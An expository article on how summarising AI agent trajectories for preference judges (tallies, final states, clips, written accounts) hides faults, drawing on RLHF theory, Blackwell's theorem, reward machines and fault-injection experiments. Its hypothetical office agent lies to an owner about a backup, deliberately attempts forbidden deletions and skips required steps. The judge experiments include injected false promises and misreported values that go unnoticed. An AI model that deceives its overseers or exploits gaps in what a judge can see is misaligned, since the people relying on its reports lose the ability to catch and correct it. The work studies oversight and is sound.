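# What information is lost when trajectories are summarised for a preference judge

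## Trajectories, summaries and the judges who read them

In preference judging, a person or an AI model compares two attempts at a task and says which was better. Developers use this method to train and test AI systems where nobody can write down a formula for good work. With AI agents, which act over many steps, the judge often sees only a shorter record of each attempt, such as a count of events, a description of how things stood at the end, a few seconds of video or a paragraph of text. The judge can only guess at what the record leaves out, and training on the verdicts passes those guesses on to the agent.

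### Agents, trajectories and policies

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, define an AI agent as a model equipped with tools that let it act in an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of the files in a folder, and sends back an action, such as a command to delete one of them. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of what the agent observed, did and (where the system records it) wrote as reasoning in one attempt.

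A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a policy maps each state of the environment to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Because actions can be chosen by probability, one policy can produce many different trajectories from the same starting point.

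Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Each step earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run, called the return. In an arcade game, the score can serve as the reward. A job such as tidying a company's shared drive has no score, so a judge evaluates the runs instead.

### From verdicts to training

The usual name for the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The version that most later work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

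- The policy acted in the environment and produced trajectories, while a standard algorithm adjusted it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
- The system picked pairs of short segments from those trajectories and sent them to a person, who chose one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
- A second network, the reward model, learned from the accumulated verdicts to predict which segments people would favour.

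The policy trains against the reward model rather than directly on the judge's verdicts. The reward model extends a small number of verdicts to a very large number of steps that no judge has seen. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The judge need not be human. Schoepp and colleagues list nine systems in which a language model or a vision-language model supplies the reward or writes the code for it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, a model is given a prompt containing the agent's tools, the user's task and two trajectories. It must write an analysis and then answer that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, or both are the same.

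To turn verdicts into rewards, developers need an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(G(A) − G(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

G is the return. If the two runs have equal returns, the judge picks A half the time. If A's return is higher by 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Some versions, such as the one in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), multiply the difference in returns by a constant that sets how decisive the judge is. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

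The formula gives each run a single number and uses only the difference between the numbers, so it cannot represent a judge with two standards that do not trade off against each other. It also treats mistakes as random, and as rarer the further apart the two numbers are. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous and added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. For verdicts from a language model, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) also tries a version with no noise, in which the run with the higher total always wins.

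Because G is a plain sum, moving a reward from early to late in the run leaves the prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that this could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent about when things happen. The reward for a step can still depend on what the agent observed at that step. The sum also excludes anything after the segment ends. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that people do not judge partial runs this way, and often favour a segment that has earned nothing so far because they expect it to go well afterwards.

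Finally, the formula assumes that the judge responds to the return of the run itself, which makes sense only if the judge saw the run. Lang and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed a judge who observes everything, and that this assumption is false for agents working with software tools in the background.

### Four kinds of summary

The full record is the complete stored trajectory, and some judges see all of it. In *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, a model compares two agents using both full trajectories, along with a separate written review of each. A summary is any shorter record made from the full one, and four kinds are common.

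An outcome tally only counts events or adds up quantities, such as files deleted, tests passed or units of insulin given. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill represent a trajectory this way, as a short list of totals without the steps, with one total for each feature that might matter. In their pandemic task, the features might include the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. In their diabetes task, a run lasts 5,760 steps, one every five minutes for 20 days, but the judge compares only a few totals. The judge is either simulated or the language model Gemini 3, which votes three times on each pair. The runs in these comparisons are imaginary and have no steps that the judge could be shown, because the method draws the totals at random from plausible ranges. Each pair differs in at most two features so that the judge can see what it is choosing between.

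Some models that do not compare pairs are also given run statistics. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, present PromptPO, a method in which a language model writes a policy as computer code, receives feedback on the policy's performance and writes a better one. The model first writes its own function for summarising runs, and the prompt suggests using the sum, minimum, maximum and mean of quantities related to the reward. These statistics keep a little more information than a tally does. A minimum records how bad the worst moment of a run was, which a sum can hide, but it does not show when that moment occurred.

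A final-state record shows only how things stood at the end, or only the agent's last message. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that uses a language model. Its program converted the outcome of an episode to text, gave it to GPT-3 with the user's objective, and asked whether the agent had met that objective. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no became 0. GPT-3 scored each run separately rather than comparing runs. The text could describe the final state, the final action or the whole trajectory, and in the longer negotiation task the examples in the prompt were complete negotiations. *Event2Reward* (2026), which trains a reward model for robots partly on comparisons between runs, is a stricter case. In its test set of 139 runs (46 successes and 93 failures), only the recorded final outcome determines which run counts as better, regardless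 of how the robot arm reached it.

Selected clips or images show a small part of the run in full. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to compare them. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states and helped training significantly more. A clip preserves the order of events within it, which a tally does not, but it omits everything that happened before and after.

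The last kind is the written account. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM4PG, a system in which fixed rules turn a run in a simple grid world into a description in ordinary language. The description covers whether the agent reached the goal, how many steps it took, which key events occurred and how well it met any extra constraints. A language model reads two descriptions and picks one, and a reward model learns from the picks through the same choice formula. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking that the agent drop a key exactly three times before opening the door, training produced agents that came close to doing so. The reward model for that task received three numbers per run, for success, steps taken and keys dropped. It would have lacked the information to reflect a request about anything else, such as where the agent dropped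 the key.

The wording of a description also matters. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a language model ranks descriptions of simulated moon landings. The task requires landing on the left, but the hand-written reward omits this requirement. With the second version of the descriptions, all five training runs learned it, with 97 to 100% of landings on the left, compared with 52% under the hand-written reward. The first version gave sharply different results, although the judge's job was the same.

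Summaries of coding agents' work follow a similar pattern. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) compresses each run into four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. These summaries help predict benchmark scores, and no preference judge reads them. The summarising model must describe observable actions and must not infer reasoning it cannot observe. This is a sensible guard against invention, but it also keeps most questions about the agent's motives out of the summary.

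### Reasons for cutting the record

The plainest reason for summarising trajectories is their length. Pilditch and colleagues examined one run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 89% of them from work the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. Transcripts of such tasks can fill hundreds of pages. The researchers describe a "human attention bottleneck", in which expert reviewers are scarce and their hours cannot grow as fast as the transcripts do.

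Model judges read faster, but every token costs money. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with one set of traces that averaged about 83,000 characters and reached about 361,000. Their system gives the judge a fixed limit of 50,000 characters. Evaluating 73 failed runs this way cost $0.42, compared with $2.46 for an existing method using the same judge model. Part of the saving comes from calling the judge once per run, where the older method calls it several times, so it can't all be attributed to shortening the traces.

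Phan and colleagues give another reason to summarise trajectories, warning that a model can lose track of details in a very long input. Repeated tool calls and wordy logs, they note, may fill most of the space while adding little to the diagnosis. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill gave a similar reason for using statistics in PromptPO. They suspected that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of individual steps, but did not test this.

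The method used to shorten a trajectory matters as much as the amount cut. Phan and colleagues' program shortens ordinary steps first and protects those with errors, because crude truncation can break the chain of cause and effect that the judge needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, uses a cruder procedure that gives the judge only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If the transcript still exceeds 12,000 characters, a marker replaces the middle. The study lists both rules as limitations.

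### Outcome feedback, process feedback and three meanings of "outcome"

Outcome feedback is a verdict on the result of a run, while process feedback is a verdict on its steps, either one by one or as a procedure. The distinction concerns what the judge returns and is separate from what the judge sees, so someone who has read every line of a log may still return one overall verdict. But nobody can give process feedback on steps that are missing from the record, whether or not training needs such feedback, which is a separate dispute.

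Researchers use "outcome" to mean at least three things. It can mean the final answer, which is the text the agent hands over when it stops. It can mean the final state of the world, as in *Event2Reward*. In theoretical work, it can mean the sum of the rewards for all the steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use this last sense in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, where they formally define outcome supervision as data in which each trajectory carries only its total reward.

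The final answer, the final state and the sum of step rewards can differ in whether they make a single run look good or bad. An agent may report that the job is finished when it is not, so that the final answer is good and the final state is bad. Or it may do something forbidden halfway through that leaves no trace in the final state but lowers the sum of step rewards, if the forbidden step carried a penalty. A proof about outcome feedback in the summed sense therefore does not apply to a judge who looks only at the final state.

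### Five runs with one tally

Suppose an office agent has to clear old files from a shared drive. Before it deletes anything, it must get the owner's approval and make a backup. Five runs end with the same tally: 40 old files deleted, 1 backup, 1 approval, 0 current files lost.

- Run A: the agent gets approval, makes the backup and then deletes the old files. Everything is in the right order.
- Run B: the agent deletes the old files first and makes the backup afterwards. While the deletion is under way, there is no copy to fall back on.
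- Run C: the agent mistypes a folder name and tries to delete current files. The folder happens to be locked, so the attempt fails.
- Run D: the agent makes the same attempt on purpose, because clearing the whole folder would finish the job sooner. The lock stops this attempt too.
- Run E: the agent gets the owner's approval by saying that it has checked the backup. It has not.

Runs C and D are near misses, meaning that a serious harm was likely at some point but did not happen. The commands in these two runs can be identical, in which case a reader can tell the slip from the shortcut only by the agent's recorded reasoning, if the system kept any. Runs B and E contain procedural violations, meaning that the agent skipped a required step, took a forbidden one or made a false statement, whatever the result. In B the agent skipped the backup required before the deletion, and in E it lied to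 the owner.

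## When two different runs look the same to the judge

The office agent's five runs differ in ways the drive's owner would care about, but a judge who reads only the tally sees the same line of text for each. That judge cannot distinguish the runs, however capable it is, as a little notation makes clear.

### A summary as a function

Let S be the rule that turns a run into the record the judge reads. When S is the office agent's tally, S(A) = S(B) = S(C) = S(D) = S(E), so the judge reads the same record for all five runs.

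A summarisation rule groups together all runs that produce the same summary. If the summary records only whether a run passed or failed, there are just two groups, and the judge can't tell one successful run from another.

Suppose that S(A) = S(B) and that the judge reads only S. Its verdict can depend only on what it reads and on chance. If it scores runs one at a time, every possible score is therefore as likely for A as for B. If it compares the two, it sees identical records that differ only in their position on the page. Position does affect model judges. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) gave a small model pairs of texts, one a damaged copy of the other. In English, the model picked the undamaged text 7 percentage points more often when that text came first. Showing A and B in both orders cancels this effect, and A then wins exactly half the time.

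Skill does not help a judge tell A from B. An experienced judge may know that most agents make the backup before deleting anything, and may guess that this one did too, but the guess applies equally to both runs.

Collecting more verdicts does not help either. It gives a more precise estimate of the judge's probabilities, but those are equal for A and B, so the extra data only confirm the tie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie means equal returns, so the reward model learns to value the two runs equally. Similarly, Lang and colleagues prove that when a run always produces the same observations, standard RLHF learns how good the run looks to the judge, even with unlimited comparisons.

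The argument applies only if the judge sees nothing but S, so it doesn't apply to a judge who can open the shared drive and check it. If a language model writes the summary, the same run may produce different wording each time. A and B are then indistinguishable when each possible summary is as likely for A as for B.

### Blackwell's comparison

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source of information more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever someone who has the first source could produce the second from it, using random draws if necessary.

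A summary meets that condition because anyone with the full record can apply S to it. For an ideal judge, a summary is therefore never more useful than the full record it came from. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a person with the fuller signal can always discard information to imitate the poorer one, but nobody can recover what the poorer one has lost.

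Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a degraded version of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Many pairs of summaries therefore have no fixed ranking. For example, neither a two-second clip nor a final-state record can be worked out from the other, so each will be the better record for some question.

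An ideal judge reads everything without effort and draws the right conclusions from it. This is a strong condition, because real judges sometimes do worse when they get more material.

QuantEcon's numerical example shows that how much harm a summary does depends on how it is used. Suppose half of all runs are sound and half are faulty, and the full record of each run gives one of three signals. A sound run gives green 60% of the time, amber 30% and red 10%, and a faulty run gives the same percentages with green and red swapped. The summary replaces each amber with green or red at random, with equal probability. It therefore shows green for 75% of sound runs and red for 75% of faulty ones.

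A judge who only has to call each run sound or faulty is right 75% of the time with either the full record or the summary. But suppose that rejecting a sound run does four times as much harm as rejecting a faulty one does good. The judge should then reject a run only if the chance that it is faulty is above 80%. In the full record, a red run has an 86% chance of being faulty, so the judge can reject the red runs and catch 60% of the faulty ones. In the summary, a red run has only a 75% chance of being faulty, so the judge should not reject any runs.

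### Which losses matter

Every useful summary gives the same record to some runs that differ. The lost information matters to a question if the correct answer is different for those runs. For example, it does no harm for a tally to omit whether a run deleted the old files alphabetically or by date. But the difference between runs A and B matters, because the owner would want to know about the late backup in B.

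Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether five language models could detect and locate faults from three kinds of shortened log. In their simulated workflows, a faulty component picks the wrong item early on, and the mistake becomes visible only when a final check fails. When asked whether a run had failed, the models scored 99.5 to 100% on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. They correctly identified the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 34 to 97% when given the full logs. Detecting failure was easy because the shortened logs still included the failed check, but the results show that a log that is nearly perfect for one purpose can be useless for another.

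Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs in which the fault began in different places but the records were byte-for-byte identical. They told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient whenever the record did not single out one origin. No model named an origin when the records held little detail, but when they held a lot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. A definite verdict is therefore poor evidence that the record contained the answer.

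### The trajectory-judge experiment

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how well model judges detect faults that a short record may hide. The agent being judged handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. A written procedure requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order is eligible. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the order is not eligible, and reply to the customer. The software does not enforce this procedure, so it will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

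A fixed script plays the agent, so its 100 clean runs are correct by construction. A program made each of the 300 faulty runs by changing one step of a clean run and replaying the altered sequence, so the recorded responses came from the environment. The faulty runs cover six types of fault, with 50 runs of each, and four of the types leave the final reply identical to the clean run's.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model. In one condition it received only the customer's request and the final reply, with an instruction not to treat the hidden steps as evidence of a failure. In the other it received the whole trajectory, with an instruction to check each step against the procedure.

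| Fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Paired discrimination of the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Pays a refund without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
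| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |

Someone who read only the third column might conclude that the reply-only judge catches three quarters of the unauthorised refunds. Paired discrimination corrects this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

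Paired discrimination is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean original. A judge that flags everything scores 0, even though it catches every fault. Mohammadi's smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones, and scored about −0.01.

For the four hidden fault types, the reply-only judge received identical text for the faulty run and the clean original. In all 151 of these pairs for which Mohammadi had verdicts on both runs, the judge gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and written explanation.

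The rates of 34% to 76% reflect how often the judge flagged clean replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occurred only when a refund was due, so the judge appeared better at finding them. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it, the rates on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

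The step-checking judge flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's alarms would be false.

### A ceiling for any reply-only judge

Two hundred of the 300 faults don't change the reply, so a judge that reads only the reply can't tell runs with those faults from clean ones. If it never flags a clean run, it can catch at most the other 100 faults, or one third of the total.

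More generally, let f be the share of the hidden faults' clean originals that the judge flags. On average it flags the hidden faults at the same rate, so:

share of faults caught ≤ (200f + 100) / 300 = 1/3 + 2f/3

Any detection rate above one third therefore has to come from false alarms. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 184 of the 300 faults, or 61%, but 109 of those flags were on runs whose reply was identical to that of a clean run. The same limit would apply to a more capable model. However, the limit depends on Mohammadi's choice of faults, and it is higher if hidden faults are rarer in practice.

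### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The two judges in the table were given different information and different instructions, so either difference could explain the gap. Mohammadi ran all four combinations of information and instructions with the 14B model in October, after publishing predictions for them. The new test also included the clean originals missing from the first, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

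| What the judge saw | What it was told to do | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

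When the judge could not see the steps, telling it to check them did not help it detect the hidden faults. (The −0.01 comes from one pair in 200, where the model gave two different verdicts on the same text.) Showing it the steps raised paired discrimination to +0.69, even though the prompt asked only about the reply. Telling it to check each step added the remaining 0.31.

That last gain came entirely from two types of fault. When the judge could see the steps but was asked only about the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that were unauthorised or issued without the eligibility check. It caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy, and 6 of the 50 cases where the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. The judge therefore needed the missing steps to detect any hidden fault, but seeing them did not ensure that it used them all.

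### The promises nobody checked

The invented promises are a clearer example. To create them, the program added one of four false sentences to an otherwise correct reply. In one, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appeared in the record. The judge with the full trajectory had the information to notice this, yet it flagged only 9 of the 50 runs. Its paired discrimination was +0.18, barely above the +0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply.

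Even the +0.18 comes mostly from one sentence, a false offer of a €10 voucher, which the judge caught all 8 times. It caught the other three sentences once in 42 attempts. The judge mentioned the reply in its explanations for 39 of the 41 misses, and in at least 11 it named the invented content and accepted it. A majority vote over three answers from the same model did not help, because in most of the misses none of the three had flagged the run. The record contained the evidence here, so a longer record would not have fixed the problem. The obvious remedy would be a separate check of the reply against the steps, which Mohammadi did not test.

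### How far the result carries

The zero on hidden faults holds for any judge that sees only the request and reply, because the two runs' records are identical. The other figures come from one simulated support desk and two small models, both much less capable than current systems.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design in a simulated hospital record system. The study had 416 faulty runs and six judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Faults included tenfold dosing errors and skipped laboratory tests. When judges saw only the task and the final answer, their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the full trajectory and were told to examine each step, their paired discrimination averaged 0.75 across all faults. Changing the wording of the instructions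 shifted the result by at most 0.10, less than in Mohammadi's test.

Ghafouri's answer-only judges scored 0.01 on faults that changed the answer, no better than on faults that didn't. A judge can see that two records differ and still be unable to tell which run is at fault. For example, a false laboratory value looks as plausible as the true one to a judge who cannot see the patient's record. Misreported values remained the hardest fault even for judges who saw the full trajectory, who scored 0.45 on them. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

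Both studies inserted the faults artificially, and real agents may fail differently. Mohammadi also let the 14B model run the support desk itself for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker, which could not detect two of the six fault types, found 13 failures, all cases of stopping too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these failures and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the 47 episodes that the checker passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. The sample is small, but it shows that a judge who reads only the reply can do reasonably well when the typical failure is visible there.

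In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) used runs from four existing benchmarks rather than inserting faults of their own. They kept the runs and the judges fixed and changed only the record. Of the verdicts that were correct on the original record, 31% failed when the new record merged several steps into one larger action, 31% when it showed only a sub-agent's result and not its work, and 20% when it replaced the earlier history with a marker. A failure was either a wrong verdict or no usable verdict. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the failed verdicts, which suggests that their absence was the main cause. Because the study started from correct verdicts, these failure rates leave out cases where the judge was wrong on the original record and right on the shorter one.

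## Order and timing

Runs A and B contain the same 42 events and differ only in their order, which the tally omits. In B, the backup comes after the 40 deletions.

### How many orders fit one tally

Suppose a run has ten events of three types: five of the first type, three of the second and two of the third. The number of different orders in which they could have happened is:

10! / (5! × 3! × 2!) = 2,520

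If all 2,520 orders consistent with the tally are equally likely, the tally omits log₂(2,520), or about 11.3, bits of information about the order. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The office agent's 42 events can occur in 42 × 41 = 1,722 orders, if the order in which the old files are deleted doesn't matter. Only two of these orders put both the approval and the backup before every deletion. An agent that worked in random order would therefore break the owner's rule almost every time, and its tally would still look perfect. Real agents tend to work in particular orders, so a judge who knows the agent can usually guess better than this. The owner needs only one extra bit in the record, to show whether both safeguards came before the deletions.

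### When the tally is enough

Sometimes the order has no value at all. Suppose that each type of event has a fixed worth, that the worths add up, and that the tally counts every type of event that has any worth. If type i occurs nᵢ times and is worth wᵢ each time, the return is:

G = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

The right-hand side contains only counts and worths, so two runs with the same tally have the same return, whatever the worths are. A judge who values runs this way loses nothing by reading the tally instead of the full run. In both A and B, the office agent's G is 40 times the worth of a deletion, plus the worth of a backup, plus the worth of an approval.

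According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most methods make a similar assumption, that the return is a sum of independent rewards, one for each pair of state and action. Under this assumption, a tally loses nothing only if it counts each action separately for each state in which the agent took it. "40 files deleted" combines deletions made in different states. If the state includes whether a backup exists, a tally that separated them would distinguish run A, which has 40 deletions with a backup in place, from run B, which has 40 without one.

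### Discounting

The formula above gives an event the same value whenever it happens. Reinforcement learning often instead multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step before it. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the tenth.

Discounting gives A and B different returns, but not for the owner's reason. Suppose the agent gets approval at step 1 in both runs. In A it makes the backup at step 2 and deletes files from step 3 to step 42. In B it deletes files from step 2 to step 41 and makes the backup at step 42. If a backup is worth b and a deletion is worth d, then:

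G(A) − G(B) = (b − d)(0.9 − 0.9⁴¹) ≈ 0.89(b − d)

Discounting favours the run that does the more valuable things early, so A scores higher only if a backup is worth more than a single deletion. If the owner sees the backup as a mere precaution, with little value of its own, the formula would rank B higher. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, notes that researchers often introduce discounting because it makes optimisation easier, not because they have a considered view about when good things should happen.

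### When a step's worth depends on what came before

The owner cares about the order because a backup protects the files only if it exists before the agent deletes them. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on the history. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, give two examples where order matters: operators must shut down a nuclear power plant in a specific sequence in an emergency, and parties to a legal matter may have to submit documents in a particular order. They suggest that tasks with non-Markovian rewards may be more common in practice than those with Markovian rewards.

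Some of these preferences cannot be expressed with step-by-step rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

To see why no reward works, let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second.

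| First state | Second state | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Action 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| Action 2 | Action 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| Action 1 | Action 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| Action 2 | Action 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable policies earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. A discount would multiply both y's by the same number, so the argument would still hold.

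An owner might want the agent to warn staff about the deletion on Monday or Tuesday, but not both, since no warning leaves them unprepared and two annoy them. The judge can apply this preference from a tally such as "1 reminder sent". The information is lost later, when a reward model that scores each step separately is used to reproduce the judge's verdicts, because it can't take Monday's reminder into account when scoring Tuesday's. Leaving events out of the record and using too simple a reward formula are different faults, and fixing one does not fix the other.

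Abel and colleagues prove that no Markovian reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies, certain rankings of policies, or certain rankings of trajectories, which are what a preference judge supplies. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some of the sets were impossible to express in nearly every setting they tried. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

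*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) identifies exactly which preferences a sum of step rewards can represent. These preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about time. Without discounting, adding the same step to the start of two histories must leave the difference in value between them unchanged. With discounting, the difference may shrink by a factor that depends only on the added step.

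The office owner's preference breaks this rule. The owner wants the agent to delete the old files after a backup but to leave them alone without one, so the earlier step reverses the preference about what should follow. Bowling and colleagues explain the two-action example in the same way, and point to later work by Abel and others that resolves it by adding information to the state. The impossibility therefore depends on how much information the description of each step includes.

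### A small memory in place of the full record

The added information can be very small. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a device that reads a stream of events and is always in one of a fixed number of memory states. Each event can move it to another memory state, and the reward depends on both the event and the memory state. In the paper's example, a simulated agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Reaching the office earns 1 if the agent has already picked up the coffee and nothing if it hasn't, although its location is the same in both cases.

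A machine for the owner's backup rule needs three memory states:

| Memory state | Next event | New memory state |
|---|---|---|
| No backup yet | Backup | Backup in place |
| No backup yet | Deletion | Deleted without backup |
| Backup in place | Backup or deletion | Backup in place |
| Deleted without backup | Anything | Deleted without backup |

Run A ends with "backup in place" and run B with "deleted without backup". If the summary includes this last memory state, the judge can tell the runs apart without reading 42 events. The machine would also detect a run that skipped the backup. Tracking the approval as well takes five memory states: neither safeguard, approval only, backup only, both, and a deletion that came too soon.

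Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward that depends on history becomes Markovian once the state includes the reward machine's memory. Ordinary training methods then work again, provided the agent can see the memory too. Rens and Raskin's treasure-hunting example shows how much a reward can vary with history. An agent that obtains a map, sells it to one jeweller and then visits a second earns nothing from the second. If it instead hires a guide and finds the treasure before visiting the second jeweller, the visit earns 35.

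A reward machine can track the order of events, which a tally ignores, but it has a fixed number of memory states, so it can't count without limit as a tally can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating what an agent should do. They found that reward machines could express some tasks that several other methods could not, and vice versa. No method was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

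Someone must also choose what the machine stores in its memory before the system discards the full record, which requires knowing in advance that the backup matters. A program must then recognise the relevant events correctly. If the program mistakes a failed backup for a completed one, the machine ends in the wrong memory state and the judge cannot detect the error. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a way to build reward machines from plain-language task descriptions, which could spare developers from writing each one by hand. In *RLAF* (2025), a similar machine is itself the preference judge. It compares trajectory segments, and a reward model learns from those comparisons.

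### Learning the memory from labels on whole runs

If nobody can write the rule down, a system may be able to learn it. In Rens and Raskin's method, the learner asks what rewards a particular sequence of events would earn, builds a candidate machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. In practice, there is rarely a teacher who can certify a whole machine, so the method tests the candidate on a limited number of sequences instead.

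In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained networks on complete runs, each labelled only with its total reward, to estimate how much each step had contributed. The reward in their five tasks depends on something missing from the agent's current state, so the networks also had to learn what to remember from earlier steps.

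| Task | What earns reward | What the current state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in a treasure zone, which costs 1 per step up to step 50 and earns 1 per step afterwards | The time |
| Moving | Being in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Where the zone is |
| Key | Being in the treasure zone after visiting a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, with more reward for a higher charge | How much the agent has charged |
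| Lunar Lander | Spending 50 steps on a landing pad, then taking off and hovering | How long the craft has spent on the pad |

The researchers compared a network without memory with three designs that carried two numbers forward from step to step. All four received the full sequence of positions in a run, but the memoryless network scored each position separately and added up the scores, so it would predict the same total for two runs that visited the same positions in a different order. On the Key task, its predictions of the total had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the three designs with memory.

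Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the learned memory as an extra input. With the best of the three designs, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward with the missing information supplied, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents that received the true reward without the missing information did poorly, which shows that the policy, like the reward model, needs the memory.

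All the labels came from a program that knew the exact reward, and an exact total is much more informative than a person's choice between two runs. To imitate human error, the researchers randomly swapped labels between runs in the four smaller tasks. On all measures but one, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best design did as badly as the memoryless network with clean labels. But people's mistakes follow patterns, so random swaps imitate them poorly.

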